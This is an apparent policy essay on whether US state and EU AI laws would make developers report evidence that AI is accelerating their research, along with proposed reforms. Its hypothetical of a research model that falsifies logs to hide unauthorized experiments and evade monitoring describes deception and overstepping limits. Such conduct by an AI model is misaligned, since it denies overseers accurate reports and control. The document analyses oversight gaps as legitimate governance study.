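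"Permitted" here means that the law provides a route that could take the information. A company can always volunteer facts about its own research, but outside an official route it may lose the protection that route provides. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page lists two kinds of developer report, critical safety incidents and summaries of internal-use assessments. The doubling fits neither category. If the company described it in an ordinary letter, SB 53's exemption from public-records requests would not clearly apply, and the state would need some other exemption to withhold the letter from a rival.

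The company would do better to assess what the doubling means for catastrophic risk and summarize that assessment. If its safety team asks whether staff can still check the model's work at twice the speed, and concludes that a dangerous failure could now go unnoticed, that is an assessment of risk from internal use, and the company would have to include it in the summaries due on 31 March. If the team only records that projects finish sooner, the company can argue that it measured productivity and did not assess risk.

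Even when the company has an assessment, it decides how much to summarize. It could report that the remaining risk was low and leave out the doubling. The state would then have to find out about the doubling and show that omitting it made the summary materially misleading. That claim would be plausible if the doubling was the team's main reason for concern.

The EU procedures offer more ways to report such evidence. A signatory must forecast when it will have a model above the highest risk tier its models have reached. If the company had expected this in March 2029 and its pace has really doubled, the remaining two years of work would take one, so the forecast should move to March 2028. If it confirms the revised framework on 15 March, the AI Office must receive it by 22 March. But the company might delay the revision or never make it, because the Code sets no fixed deadline for deciding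 that a forecast is out of date, and the company could say that three fast months don't establish a trend.

The research model could also appear in the July update of the Model Report for the company's best released model, as one of the tools for developing that model further. But the update needs only a high-level description, so the AI Office might learn that the company uses AI heavily in research without learning that research has doubled in speed.

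### If the model also deceived its developer

The false logs would probably meet the conditions on deceptive techniques and on subverting monitoring, and nobody had designed the work as a test of deception. The states' reporting duty would then depend on whether the model deceived the company "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

A state lawyer could use the doubling to help prove this. A model that hides some of its research might pass hidden flaws to the models it helps to build, and a company moving twice as fast has less time to find them. The company would answer that the law refers to the *manner* of the deception, meaning what the model did to the logs, so the speed of the company's projects would be irrelevant. The company's reading fits the wording more closely, but the deception and the faster research aren't always separate, since a model may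 deceive its monitors while doing the work that speeds research up.

Even if the company had to report, it might not have to mention the doubling, because a few sentences on the false logs and why they qualified could be enough. An official would learn that a research model had deceived its developer but could easily miss that the same model had greatly sped up the company's work.

In Europe, the deception would at most be a near miss until someone suffered one of the four harms. But the AI Office's Code treats a near miss involving a "similar model" as a possible reason to update a Model Report. If the company sold a model similar to the research model, it would have trouble claiming that its earlier safety case was unaffected. It would have a reasonable time to revise the report and then five business days to send it.

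### If an employee thinks management is hiding the finding

The other variant involves no deception by the model. An employee sees the figures on 1 March and comes to believe that management is suppressing them. No law requires her to report, so the question is whether she may do so safely.

| Her position | Protected for reporting faster research alone? | Protected if she reasonably suspects a violation? | To whom, and by when |
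|---|---|---|---|
| Covered employee in California | Only if she has reasonable cause to see a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk | Yes | The Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people in the company; no deadline |
| Any other employee in California | No | Yes | A government agency or certain people in the company; no deadline |
| Employee in New York | Only if she reasonably sees a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety | Yes | A public body, usually after trying to tell her employer; no deadline |
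| Employee in Illinois | Only if she believes in good faith in such a danger | Yes | A government agency; no deadline |
| Employee in the EU | Only if it also reveals a breach | Yes | The AI Office, which should normally give feedback by 1 June |

A covered employee in California could also report through the company's anonymous internal process, and should receive a first update within about a month.

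Suppressing the figures is not automatically illegal, but it would violate SB 53 if the company left an existing assessment out of its summary, broke a promise in its framework or made a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk. If management plans to leave an assessment out of the summary due on 31 March, then on 1 March the company has not yet missed that deadline. Section 1107.1 protects a covered employee who reasonably believes that the developer "has violated" the law, so she might have to wait a month for that protection unless she could point to a danger or an earlier breach.

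The danger test is also hard to meet. A report that research is going twice as fast describes a trend. It would come much closer to describing a specific danger if it added that the monitors now miss a third of the model's unauthorized actions and that the model can attack hospital networks. An employee who sees only the productivity figures may know the most important fact and still be unable to describe the danger precisely enough for the law to protect her.

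Employees of publicly traded companies may have another route, because federal securities law protects them when they report suspected fraud on investors. Anthropic is preparing to go public, according to ETV Bharat. If it does, an employee's protection under this law would depend on what the company had told its shareholders, whether or not the public was in danger.

These distinctions matter because SB 53 relies heavily on insiders. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, argues that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, which leaves the state dependent on press reports, whistleblowers' tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. Journalists and prosecutors are especially unlikely to discover a finding about internal research speed on their own.

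### The best case that present law is enough

The California Legislature wrote in SB 53 that the state needs a law to "track the frontier of artificial intelligence research and alert policymakers and the public". That goes beyond tracking products and accidents. The Legislature also wanted the government to be able to respond when dangerous capabilities emerge, and it told courts to construe the Act liberally to achieve its purposes. If "any assessment of catastrophic risk" could mean either a formal risk study or any serious internal analysis of the danger, this instruction favours the wider meaning.

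The wider meaning also fits how the law treats loss of control. A catastrophic risk can come from a developer's "development" or "use" of a model that evades its control, and every large developer must describe how it assesses and manages the risk from internal use. When AI does more of the research and does it faster, people have less time to understand each change. Anthropic warned when it published its index that AI's growing role could make increasingly capable systems harder for humans to understand or control. After that warning, the company would struggle to defend a loss-of-control assessment that ignored the pace of its research. If the assessment had to consider the pace, an honest summary of it might have to mention the pace too.

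Arnold and Llerena criticize the state laws, but even they give "surprising developments in AI research and development" as an example of what internal-use assessments might reveal. They worry that states couldn't share such information, so they must be assuming that some companies will submit it.

The European case is stronger because the wording of the AI Office's Code is more direct. The Code lists "capabilities to automate AI research and development" among the possible sources of systemic risk. Its definition of loss of control includes risks from self-improvement and from models "autonomously creating or improving AI models or AI systems". Signatories must consider loss of control for every model with systemic risk. They also accept that research and development trajectories should inform how they identify risks, and that the Code should be read according to its purpose. A signatory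 that knew its research had doubled in speed and never considered what this meant for loss of control would struggle to show that it had followed these procedures.

The AI Act also lets the AI Office demand information it needs to check compliance without waiting for the company, so the Office could ask every signatory how the use of AI has changed its forecasts. On this view, regulators already have the routes they need, but they have to insist on good answers.

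### The best case that it is not

Even under a liberal construction of the statute, research that simply goes faster isn't a critical safety incident, because three of the four kinds require harm and the other requires deception. The California Legislature also connected incident reporting with "the post-deployment impacts of artificial intelligence", which suggests it didn't have in mind an unreleased model doing research.

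A further problem, which also affects the summaries, is that the definition of catastrophic risk requires all the harm to come from a "single incident". Faster research would more often raise many risks slightly, by bringing stronger models sooner and giving everyone less time to prepare. A company could honestly conclude that this is important but that it can't identify one foreseeable incident that would result.

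Some of the feared harms may not fit SB 53's definition. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, an account of an expert workshop held by a Georgetown University research centre, describes increasingly automated AI research as a potential source of "major strategic surprise". If one country's developers suddenly pulled far ahead, other governments might regard this as the most important security event of the decade. Their lead would meet the definition only if it created a material risk of casualties or property damage in a single incident.

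The largest gap is that none of the American laws explicitly requires a company to measure how much AI speeds up its research. According to the California Assembly's analysis, SB 53 sets no particular standards for developers' public disclosures about risk, and the section on internal-use summaries sets none either. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) argue that existing data consist mainly of capability benchmarks, which may not reflect real-world automation. They recommend that companies start tracking direct measures, such as the share of research spending that goes to capital. A company that declined to do so would probably break no American law. Arnold and Llerena point out that if reporting depends on a risk assessment with no required contents, companies have a reason to do the assessment badly or skip it.

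A careful company could also miss acceleration if it asks only whether AI can replace its researchers. It may truthfully answer "no" in every quarterly summary while its pace of research doubles. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found that the argument in Anthropic's February risk report did not account for the possibility of substantial acceleration before AI fully automates research.

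People close to these laws seem to think they are incomplete. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead author, includes recursive self-improvement among the challenges California still has to address. OpenAI believes developers "should be required" to track their progress toward it publicly, and promised to keep publishing even without a requirement. A company's view of the law isn't binding, but OpenAI evidently didn't think it already had a duty to publish.

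The European procedures have their own weaknesses. Meta hasn't accepted them, a model that a company keeps internal may never need its own report, and someone at the AI Office has to notice what a forecast implies. The chairs who drafted the safety chapter of the office's Code warned that following frontier developments was "nobody's job" there and urged the office to create a foresight unit.

The argument that the incident rules don't cover evidence of faster AI research is clearly stronger than the argument that they do, because their wording leaves little room for it. The answer is less clear for California's summaries. Faster research can be part of an assessment of catastrophic risk, and a company that wants to warn the state has a lawful, confidential way to do so. But California's law does much less to make an unwilling company look for such evidence or write it down. The European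 rules put more pressure on such a company, at least while it keeps placing new models on the market.

### Readings that nobody has tested

No court appears to have decided whether "any assessment" includes an informal analysis of research speed, whether SB 53 implicitly requires companies to make assessments, or whether faster research can help show that a deception increased catastrophic risk. It is also unclear whether an employee could describe acceleration as a specific danger. In the EU, the Commission has not said publicly when faster research "materially undermines" a Model Report, and the dispute over models that never reach the market affects all of its relevant powers.

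Anthropic's promised analysis of its own acceleration may be the first test of California's summary requirement. If the analysis considers catastrophic risk from internal use, the company must summarize that part for Cal OES on whatever schedule it has chosen. The schedule and the summary are both confidential, so the public may not learn whether the state received the finding or what it concluded from it.

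## Should the laws be changed so that they carry such warnings?

Most proposals to widen the reporting laws respond to the break-ins of 2026. Regulators would learn more from them about models that misbehave, but little about how fast research is going. A few proposals deal directly with evidence of acceleration. The trigger for a report matters most in each, because if only an event can trigger one, a developer whose research has doubled in speed may have nothing to report, however short the deadline.

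### Reporting incidents before anyone is hurt

Arnold and Llerena would require reports of model theft and loss of control even when nobody has been harmed. They would also have companies report whatever is most likely to change how the government or the public understands the risks. That could include unexpected information, signs of advanced capability in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, and failures of safety or security. Deception or loss of control would require a report, but a company couldn't avoid reporting just by arguing that neither had occurred.

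California officials have taken up part of this idea. In *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), issued on 18 September, Governor Newsom asked for advice on adding "a range of loss-of-control incidents" to the definition of a critical safety incident. He released the resulting 85-page report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on 18 November. Its proposals would extend disclosure to cases like the Hugging Face break-in, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026). They would also shorten the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026).

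In the earlier example, a company confirms on 1 March 2027 that its research has doubled in speed and that its research model falsified logs to hide unauthorized experiments. Under a rule that covered loss of control without harm, the company would probably have to report the experiments and the logs by 3 March. It would no longer matter whether the deception demonstrated increased catastrophic risk. But the company still wouldn't have to report the doubling, because faster research isn't a loss of control. Arnold and Llerena's wider test might cover the doubling as unexpected information, though a company that had planned to double its pace could say the doubling was expected.

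OpenAI's proposal is narrower. In August it asked California to require developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for potential serious incidents, which it described as conduct that could get past another organization's security controls and compromise its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. This would help by covering models before release. But falsifying the developer's own logs would not qualify, because no other organization is involved, and neither would faster research. A duty to monitor also would not by itself require developers to tell the state what they find.

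Some people suspect that OpenAI would benefit commercially. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Darren Kimura, the head of an AI control company, who thinks the extra costs could create a "moat" around established developers, though he accepts that the safeguards may be needed anyway. OpenAI made a similar argument about costs in 2025, when it warned Newsom that large firms could absorb compliance costs that early-stage teams often could not.

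His objection is stronger against new security requirements, which take a lot of engineering and computing power, than against reporting. A company that already tracks its research could fill in a quarterly form with little extra work. Legislators could also require the form only from large frontier developers, as SB 53 does with internal-use summaries.

Removing the harm requirement could also send the state too many trivial reports. OpenAI alone counted more than 80 losses of control during testing. If each one required a separate report within 48 hours, a single developer could take up much of Cal OES's time. Arnold and Llerena suggest keeping most reports short and requiring longer ones only for a narrower set of events. Companies could also send a short notice first and explain later, or combine reports and make them anonymous. A developer might then notify the state quickly of a break-in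 at another company and list its minor escapes once a quarter.

Any such system needs a workable definition of an incident. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of a proposed federal framework, warns that four years after Congress passed a cyber incident reporting law in 2022, there was still no settled definition of a reportable "critical" incident. Including incidents that harmed no one would make this problem worse, because people generally know when someone has been injured but can disagree about whether a model was out of control.

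### A federal bill that names acceleration

The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in Congress in June 2026, would require reports about models that companies use only internally, according to an August 2026 report on automated AI research by the Institute for Progress, a think tank. A company would have to report a model that "when unprompted, has demonstrated the ability to materially accelerate or automate" AI research and development. The bill specifically includes acceleration that could greatly shorten the time needed to develop more capable systems.

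This seems to describe the March 2027 example, but the words "when unprompted" could exclude it. If staff had assigned the research model its experiments, the company could argue that the model was prompted and that the bill covers only models that start doing AI research on their own initiative. That reading would exclude most of the automation that companies measured in 2026, because people still set the research priorities. A supporter of the bill could reply that "unprompted" excludes only abilities that a test was designed to bring out. Congress could settle this by deleting the phrase.

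The bill also concerns a model's ability to speed up research, so a company might report once, when a model first showed that ability, and never have to say whether the pace later doubled or quadrupled. This is the main weakness of using incident reports to track acceleration, which usually develops over months. Legislators could define an event to report, such as the first quarter in which research went twice as fast as in 2025, but they would need an agreed way to measure that speed. Regular reports avoid the need to choose a single moment that triggers a report.

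### Regular reports with required contents

Arnold and Llerena favour periodic reports on unreleased models, with minimum contents set by law. They cite METR and other evaluators, who argue that a regular schedule saves time and removes the incentive to rush an assessment just before a release. Regular reports also suit warnings of acceleration, because an official with four quarterly reports can see whether a speed-up is lasting, whereas a single report may reflect one unusually good project.

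The FRONTIER Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, would create a federal version of California's internal-use summary. According to the Institute for Progress, developers would periodically send the Department of Commerce a confidential summary of "an assessment of catastrophic risks arising from internal use" and would have 72 hours to report critical safety incidents. As under SB 53, a company could avoid sending the summary by not assessing these risks, unless another part of the bill required an assessment.

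A law could fix this by listing questions that every large developer must answer, whether or not it had done an assessment. The Institute for Progress suggests several measures that could go on such a list, although it is discussing what companies should publish voluntarily:

- how the number of human research staff and the use of AI in research are changing;
- what kinds of task the company gives to AI, and how often people review or intervene;
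- how far internal models are ahead of released ones;
- how quickly the company's models are improving, and what is driving the improvement.

If the March 2027 company had to answer the last question every quarter, it would struggle to leave out the doubling without giving a misleading answer. A question about human intervention would also help an official judge the danger, since a doubling in research speed is more worrying if it happened because nobody checks the work than if the amount of checking stayed the same.

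If a rule covered only existing measurements, companies might respond by measuring less. A developer that ran a controlled trial of how much AI speeds up its research would have to report an alarming result, while a rival that hadn't measured could truthfully report nothing. Requiring every report to include certain measurements would reduce the rival's advantage but not remove it. A company could still choose a crude method or an early baseline that made the change look small, so officials would need to see the method along with the result.

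### Which measure to require

California's November report proposes requiring developers to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, according to Jefferson Public Radio. Computing power is a more practical measure than staff surveys or estimates of time saved, because companies pay for it and keep records of it. They can't easily claim not to know the figure, and an auditor can check it.

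But the law would have to define what counts. Suppose a company's research uses 100 units of compute in a quarter. It uses 10 to run the AI agents that plan experiments and write code, 60 to run the experiments those agents designed, and 30 to run experiments that people designed. The company could report 10 units if only the agents count, or 70 if their experiments count too. The Institute for Progress suggests comparing the compute used for AI-designed and human-designed experiments, which in this example gives a ratio of two to one. The ratio would show how much of the experimental work had passed to AI.

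None of these figures measures the speed of research. A better model might double the pace with no more compute, and even doubling a company's compute might not bring results any sooner. Compute would therefore work better as one required item in a periodic report than as the only one. Chan and colleagues likewise recommend tracking several measures.

The Institute for Progress wants companies to publish such metrics voluntarily and opposes a legal duty to disclose them. It would limit mandatory public disclosure to how companies manage risk, but it supports incident reports to the government, including under the AI Incident Reporting Act. This approach has some appeal because the state wouldn't have to choose a technical measure that may soon be out of date. But voluntary figures are hard to compare. Anthropic published the share of work that Claude leads, while OpenAI published how many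 agent-days of work it gets for each human day. A mandate might be most useful for setting a common definition.

Secrecy is a serious concern. As AI takes over more research, the Institute for Progress expects companies' model weights and research advances to become more valuable to foreign intelligence services and rivals. It still thinks the risks of disclosure are manageable, because most leading developers in the United States and China probably already understand the general technical metrics, and because the public interest in a company's automation of its own research outweighs the commercial sensitivity. It makes an exception for some cutting-edge breakthroughs.

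I find this more convincing for results than for methods. A rival would gain less from learning that a developer's research had doubled in speed than from learning which bottlenecks the developer had removed. A law could require developers to report the speedup confidentially and let auditors inspect the methods on the company's premises. Some risk would remain, since even the speedup figure alone could affect a share price or help a rival predict when the next model will arrive.

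### Notice when a model crosses a threshold

Legislators could instead require notice when AI reaches a certain level of research ability, much as the EU requires notice when a model passes a compute threshold. They could start with the thresholds companies have already set for themselves. A company that found its AI had crossed one would have, for example, two weeks to tell the government.

A rule requiring companies to give notice when they reach their own thresholds would be easy to write into law but also easy to avoid. The companies' thresholds differ, so similar findings might lead to a notice from one company and nothing from another. A company could also raise its threshold or put off deciding whether it had reached it.

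A threshold set by law would treat companies equally, but the Institute for Security and Technology points out that there are no agreed methods for evaluating recursive self-improvement or loss of control. It criticizes the federal proposal for leaving the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, to develop these methods later with the companies being evaluated. The Institute for Progress also wants CAISI to work with companies, but on threshold guidelines written in advance, with input from outside evaluators and others.

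Some definitions of recursive self-improvement would also produce a warning too late. In the Carnegie report, Ziosi and colleagues define it as the point when AI *fully* automates AI research. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) similarly describes a model that designs its successor without human input. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated that full automation will come in 2028, while a simple METR model has AI automating more than 99 per cent of research tasks by 2032, according to the Institute for Progress. Research could become several times faster before either date, so a useful notice would need a lower trigger based on partial automation.

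Newsom's November report goes beyond notice and recommends giving the state power to cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement. Officials would need evidence about whether AI research is accelerating to use that power sensibly, so they would have a good reason to collect it. Companies would have a stronger reason to play that evidence down, since reporting honestly might lead to a limit on their research. If California adopts a cap, it will need independent checks on the companies' figures more than it does now.

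Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* says the current approach relies mostly on faith in the laboratories, but opposes safety or security standards for now because its writer doubts that policymakers could design them well. That is a better argument against a cap than against reporting. If officials know too little to set good standards, a few years of comparable reports could help them learn.

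### Powers to ask questions and people to understand the answers

A fixed list of questions will go out of date as research changes. Arnold and Llerena therefore want agencies to have narrow authority to revise what companies report, and to stop asking about events that the agencies already understand well. New York's new office already has some of this authority and could use it from January 2027 to ask about research speed, though a company might challenge a rule that went beyond the statute's purposes. Cal OES would need new legislation to do the same.

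They also want agencies to have investigative powers, because officials often don't know which details they need until they have read a report. If a company wrote that its research had doubled in speed and the remaining risk was low, an official could ask to see the analysis behind that conclusion. Without such powers, officials might be unable to check a company's claims, even if the law specified what a report must contain.

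Under California's proposed system of independent verification, licensed organizations would assess models throughout development and give state regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. That would address a weakness of METR's review of Anthropic, in which the company redacted much of the published report. But the findings would cover the acceleration of AI research only if the state's standards required verifiers to look for it.

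Verifiers may also hesitate to criticize their clients. Jefferson Public Radio reports that Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories. The November report suggests that the state consider assigning evaluators itself instead of letting companies choose them. Evaluators would then have less to lose by reporting an unwelcome finding.

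Interpreting the evidence is hard even for specialists. The Institute for Progress notes that Anthropic's measurements suggested faster growth in capabilities after its Mythos models, while Epoch AI's independent measurements showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. An official who received both would have to work out whether the results conflicted or the two groups were measuring different things. Newsom's budget proposed two positions for Cal OES's work on SB 53, whereas the Institute for Progress wants CAISI to have 184 staff and at least $84 million a year, with some of its experts placed inside the companies.

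At least one specialist, Michael Chen, who co-wrote the Carnegie report, now works at Cal OES. According to the report, the triage of incident information is one of the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. But a state agency will probably never match a well-funded federal centre, and the companies can hire away its experts. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who also co-wrote the report, now works for Anthropic and gave its favourable response to parts of the November proposals.

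This is a strong reason to share reports with the federal government. Arnold and Llerena argue that most of the effort is over once a company has produced the information, so locking it inside a state agency wastes it. California could solve much of the problem with a short amendment adding internal-use summaries to the documents Cal OES may send to federal bodies. The amendment could reduce the risk of leaks by limiting recipients to those with secure systems and relevant expertise, such as CAISI. Arnold and Llerena would also let governments warn the public and vulnerable companies where appropriate. That makes sense for a software flaw, but outsiders could rarely protect themselves against the speed of a company's research.

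### Wider protection for insiders

The November report also proposes extending whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees. Ganz and Koch write in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return* that protections for outside evaluation organizations were dropped from SB 53 at the last minute. They object that the law relies on individuals who may lose their jobs to report a specific danger, but doesn't require companies to update an assessment when they discover a new risk.

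Requiring companies to report how much AI has sped up their research would do more to protect warnings about acceleration than extending whistleblower protections to more people. Hiding the figure would then be illegal, and California's general whistleblower law would protect any employee who reasonably suspected a violation, including a product engineer who could not explain how faster research might kill anyone. Covering more people wouldn't be enough by itself, because a contractor covered on the same terms as SB 53's covered employees would have the same difficulty describing acceleration as a specific danger.

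### What had changed by December 2026

No amendment widening SB 53's list of critical safety incidents appears to have become law by December 2026. The November recommendations aren't binding, and legislators couldn't introduce new bills until 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work quickly with legislators to put "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority into law", according to Jefferson Public Radio.

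| Measure | Stage | How it would treat acceleration evidence |
|---|---|---|
| SB 813 and AB 1405 (California) | Signed in September 2026 | No new reports; rules for outside verifiers and auditors |
| *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* (California) | Recommendations, November 2026 | Disclosure of compute used to automate AI development |
| OpenAI's request | Public request, August 2026 | Not covered |
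| AI Incident Reporting Act (federal) | Introduced in June 2026 | Named, but perhaps only for "unprompted" ability |
| FRONTIER Act (federal) | Introduced in July 2026 | Only if part of an assessment of catastrophic risk |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (federal) | Introduced in May 2025 | Protected if the warning shows a danger or a violation |

SB 53's yearly review won't fill the gap. It covers only the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, which determine whom the law regulates. The review could lead legislators to extend the law to a laboratory that automates its research but has little revenue. However, it doesn't cover the definition of a critical safety incident or the contents of an internal-use summary.

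The states can change their own laws more easily than Congress can pass a new one. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes a common starting point: California, New York and Illinois all rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. But the federal government may try to stop them. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and asked his advisers to draft federal legislation that would override many of them. An executive order can't repeal a state law, and SB 53 took effect a few weeks later. Congress could override it, though, as the draft Great American AI Act would do for three years, so a state could lose the power to require a report it had spent a year designing.

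The November elections improved the prospects for a federal reporting duty but did not make it likely. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, counts at least 250 Democratic seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. If every Democrat agreed, overcoming a filibuster would take four Republican senators, and overriding a veto would take 11 Republican senators and about 40 Republican representatives. Wiblin sees some signs of support on that scale for whistleblower protection and mandatory incident reporting to Congress, and suggests attaching measures to bills that Congress has to pass. An incident-reporting law passed that way might still not cover accelerating AI research, because a break-in at a company is much easier to explain to 67 senators than a change in the pace of research.

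The White House prefers voluntary measures. On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. Earlier that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same.

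Embedded evaluators could see acceleration sooner than any regulator, because they would work near the teams whose projects were speeding up. They could also notice when a company stopped collecting an awkward figure. But neither the accord nor the companies' promises give them a legal right to tell a government what they find. In his September order, Newsom asked whether California should require large developers to have verifiers on site. If the state did, and also required the verifiers to report on the pace of research, it would have evidence about acceleration that didn't depend on the company's own summary.
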